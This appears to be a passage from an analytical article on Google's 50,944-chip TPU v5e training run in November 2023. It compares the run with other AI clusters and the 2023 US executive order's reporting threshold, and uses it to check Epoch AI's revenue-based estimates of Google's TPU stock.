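The choice of number format matters more for chips that run no faster in 8-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit. A TPU v4, for example, counts as 0.28 of an H100 in 16-bit but only 0.14 in 8-bit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, now converts by 8-bit speed, though it used 16-bit speed for an estimate of Google's stock of chips in 2024. It cautions that the conversion is approximate, since chips also differ in memory, bandwidth and software, and that it works best for training. The 50,944 v5e chips have about the same total memory as 10,150 H100s (815 terabytes versus 812), but Google's memory was spread over five times as many chips, which had to exchange data with one another.

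### Was it the largest?

Anantharaman compared the cluster with Frontier, a US government supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which he said had 37,888 AMD MI250X chips. Google's cluster had a third more chips, but Frontier's total 16-bit peak is about 14.5 exa-FLOP/s (383 TFLOP/s per chip), 45% above Google's. The chip comparison also depends on how chips are counted, because each MI250X contains two processors that software treats as separate devices. Counting those separately gives Frontier about 75,000. Google's claim was about language-model training jobs rather than machines, so these figures don't contradict it.

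Nvidia's entry in the MLPerf benchmark is a closer rival because it was also a language-model job. Epoch AI's table of computing clusters dates it to 8 November 2023, the day of Google's announcement. Nvidia's 10,752 H100s had a combined peak of 10.6 exa-FLOP/s, 6% more than Google's 50,944 TPUs. Nvidia's estimate of eight days for a full GPT-3 run implies a useful speed of about 5.6 exa-FLOP/s, close to Google's measured 5.32 exa-OP/s. Google's job was therefore the largest by number of chips, as Google claimed, but not by peak speed.

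The table below separates systems that an owner had installed from those that ran a single disclosed or reported job. All the chip counts except the one for Colossus come from Epoch AI, whose count for Frontier is slightly lower than Google's.

| System | Chips | 16-bit peak (exa-FLOP/s) | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft cluster for GPT-4 | 25,000 A100 | 7.8 | April 2022 | Job, from outside reports |
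| Google, Oklahoma | 32,768 TPU v4 | 9.0 | May 2022 | Installed |
| Frontier | 37,632 MI250X | 14.4 | May 2022 | Installed |
| Google's run | 50,944 TPU v5e | 10.0 | November 2023 | Job |
| Nvidia and CoreWeave, Eos | 10,752 H100 | 10.6 | November 2023 | Job |
| Microsoft Azure, Eagle | 14,400 H100 | 14.2 | November 2023 | Installed |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | 16,384 H100 | 16.2 | July 2024 | Job |
| xAI, Colossus | 200,000 H100 and H200 | 200 | March 2025 | Installed |

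The v5e cluster's 16-bit peak was only 11% higher than that of Google's Oklahoma site 18 months earlier, although its 8-bit peak was more than twice as high. Its 16-bit peak was about 29% higher than that of the cluster that reportedly trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Epoch AI's table quotes an outside estimate that GPT-4's training took 2.15 × 10^25 operations over 90 to 100 days. At 5.32 exa-OP/s, Google's cluster would perform that many operations in about 47 days, provided the model fitted in a pod.

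Microsoft's Eagle, a larger system than Google's, appeared within a week. In July 2024, Meta disclosed a training job with 61% more peak computing power than Google's, using a third as many chips. Unlike Google's benchmark, Meta's job produced a finished model.

The end of the chip-count record is harder to date. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists Colossus with 200,000 chips by March 2025, nearly four times Google's number, and says Grok-3 was trained there. Grok-3's training run would have broken Google's record if it used just over a quarter of Colossus's chips at once.

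The cluster was also well below the reporting threshold in an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, nine days before the announcement. The order required owners to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second. Because the order counted integer operations, the relevant figure for Google's cluster is its 8-bit peak of 20 exa-OP/s, a fifth of the threshold. Google would have needed about 254,000 v5e chips, or nearly 1,000 pods, in a single data center to reach that level. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

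### A minimum for Google's stock

The run proves that in the autumn of 2023 Google had at least 50,944 working v5e chips that it could spare from other work. This is stronger evidence than many cluster announcements provide, because the job could run only if the chips existed and worked together. Oracle, for instance, said in March 2023 that its cloud could scale to 32,768 A100 chips in one cluster, but Epoch AI notes that Oracle may never have built one that large.

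The 50,944-chip figure is a weak guide to Google's total computing power because it excludes every other TPU generation, as well as v5e chips that were serving customers, running Google's products or waiting for installation. Google might have stopped at 199 pods because it had no more to spare, or because the job was already near GKE's limit on the number of machines.

### Why the run is missing from Epoch's analysis

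Epoch AI's cluster table lists the run as "Google TPUv5e", with 50,944 chips and about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI treats the system's existence as confirmed, but marks "Single cluster?" as "Unclear".

Pilz and colleagues left the run out of their main study because they define an AI supercomputer as a system on one continuous campus. They removed 36 entries that failed this test or might have. The analyzed set contains 94,856 Google chips, of which about 72,000 are TPU v4s. The remaining 23,000 or so are fewer than half the number used in the run, so the set can't include it. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) applies the same rule to the version of the data it recommends downloading.

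Anantharaman doesn't say where the chips were, and by the end of 2023 Google had trained large models across several data centers, so the chips may not all have been at one site. They may at least have been in one region, because the job's machines would have fitted within the limit for one GKE cluster, and each cluster belongs to a single region. But a region can include more than one campus.

Pilz and colleagues also considered a definition with no limit on distance, under which any system able to train large models would qualify. They rejected it because public reports almost never describe the networks in enough detail. Google's post is an exception. It gives the bandwidth between pods and shows a job running across them, so the system used for the run would probably have qualified under that definition.

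Including this run's 50,944 chips would have raised the number of Google chips in the study by 54%, to 145,800, and Google's share of total computing power from 2.3% to about 3%. The study covers less than 4% of all TPUs, compared with at least 20% of H100s, so the gap in coverage would still have been large. Nvidia sells to many customers who like to announce their clusters, while Google mostly installs TPUs in its own data centers and has less reason to publicize them.

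The cluster table also estimates the run's peak power at 14.8 megawatts and its hardware cost at about $160 million, both of which are probably too low. Epoch AI's formula multiplies chip power by 1.82 for other equipment in the servers and by 1.14 for cooling and other overheads, so the power estimate implies 140 watts per chip. The group's newer table of chip sales uses 225 watts, which would raise the total to about 24 megawatts. That table also prices the chips at about $2,700 each, which would bring their cost to $138 million before servers and networking.

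### Estimating the stock from Broadcom's revenue

Neither of Epoch AI's two methods for estimating Google's total stock uses the run as an input. Its current method starts from the accounts of Broadcom, the company that turns Google's TPU designs into finished chips and arranges their manufacture. Epoch AI describes the following steps, shown here with its figures for 2024:

1. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion in revenue from AI chips and networking. Its executives said custom chips made up 65% to 70% of such revenue, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion.
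2. Meta, the other main customer, spent about $1 billion. Subtracting that leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.
3. Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs Broadcom to make, from the prices of silicon, memory, packaging and other parts. It then divides by one minus Broadcom's profit margin to get the price Google pays. A v5e that costs $1,080 to make would sell for $2,700 at a 60% margin.
4. It estimates what share of production went to each TPU generation, then divides Google's spending by the average price.

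The model repeats the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median and a range. The production shares are the weakest input because they rest largely on conversations with experts. The same spending buys more than twice as many v5e chips as larger v5p chips, so an error in the shares changes the total. The estimates for 2023 are less certain than those for 2024 and 2025, when Broadcom and analysts disclosed more.

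Adding up the medians in Epoch AI's quarterly table gives the number of v5e chips Google had bought by the time of the run.

| Period | v5e chips bought | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2022 (partial) | 15,803 | 15,803 |
| January–March 2023 | 39,100 | 54,903 |
| April–June 2023 | 119,810 | 174,713 |
| July–September 2023 | 248,952 | 423,665 |
| October–December 2023 | 387,909 | 811,574 |

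The run used the equivalent of 12% of the v5e chips that the model estimates were bought by the end of September, and 6% of those bought by the end of the year. The run is therefore consistent with the model, but this is a very loose check, because the September total could be eight times too high and still cover the run. Even the low-end quarterly estimates add up to about 288,000 chips. The timing is almost as loose a check. The model's running total passes 50,944 in March 2023, so the run would contradict the model only if chips took more than seven months to get from Broadcom into a working cluster.

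Pilz and colleagues cite a report that Google's TPU production probably reached 2 million in 2023. Epoch AI's table gives about 1 million for all TPU types that year, nearly 800,000 of them v5e. The run can't show which estimate is closer, because its 50,944 chips are only about 2.5% of the larger figure and 5% of the smaller.

The general method is easier to test on Nvidia, because its chief executive has disclosed sales totals. Epoch AI used its revenue model to estimate sales of 4.3 million for Nvidia's Hopper generation, compared with a disclosed 4 million, and 2.54 million for the newer Blackwell generation, compared with a disclosed 3 million. Errors for TPUs are likely to be larger, because Google's spending is itself an estimate.

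Epoch AI's record of changes includes large revisions to such estimates. In January 2026 it shifted v5e production earlier and assumed faster moves to new TPU generations. This raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%, but of their combined computing power by 36%. Two months later, after Amazon disclosed how many Trainium2 chips it had, Epoch AI cut its estimate of that number from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. It had based the higher estimate mainly on data centers rather than revenue, but the correction shows how much one company disclosure can matter. Google's disclosure of the run covered only a single job, so it couldn't correct estimates of the company's total chips in the same way.

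### From 2024 to the end of 2025

In 2024, Epoch AI used an earlier method to estimate Google's TPU stock. It combined production estimates from the semiconductor research firm TechInsights with a report from SemiAnalysis, another such firm, that Google had "millions" of TPUs in data centers drawing more than a gigawatt. The stock would equal about 650,000 H100s if all of it were as energy-efficient as the TPU v4. The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power* reported the estimate as at least 600,000.

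The newer revenue model gives a similar total, about 650,000 H100-equivalents by the end of September 2024. The agreement is partly luck, because the newer model leaves out TPUs bought before late 2022 and uses 8-bit speed, which halves the v4's weight compared with the earlier estimate.

Growth then accelerated as Google moved to faster chips. The medians in Epoch AI's table add up to 3.1 million H100-equivalents of TPUs by early November 2025. Google also buys Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI estimates that it accounted for about 8% of Nvidia's data center revenue through 2024 and 9% in 2025, which adds roughly another million H100-equivalents. If deliveries continued at October's rate, the combined total would have reached about 4.7 million by the end of 2025. This is a rough projection, but Epoch AI likewise concludes that Google had more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at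 the end of 2025.

| Estimate of Google's stock | Size | The run as a share |
|---|---|---|
| TPUs bought from late 2022 to the end of 2023 | 207,000 H100-equivalents | 4.9% |
| All TPUs, 2024 | At least 600,000 H100-equivalents | At most 1.7% |
| TPUs bought from late 2022 to early November 2025 | 3.1 million H100-equivalents | 0.3% |
| TPUs and Nvidia chips, end of 2025 (projected) | About 4.7 million H100-equivalents | 0.2% |

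These totals measure what Google owns, which is more than it has for its own models. Epoch AI counts every TPU as Google's, including those Google rents to customers such as the AI developer Anthropic. The totals also include chips as soon as Broadcom delivers them, which may be months before they are used.
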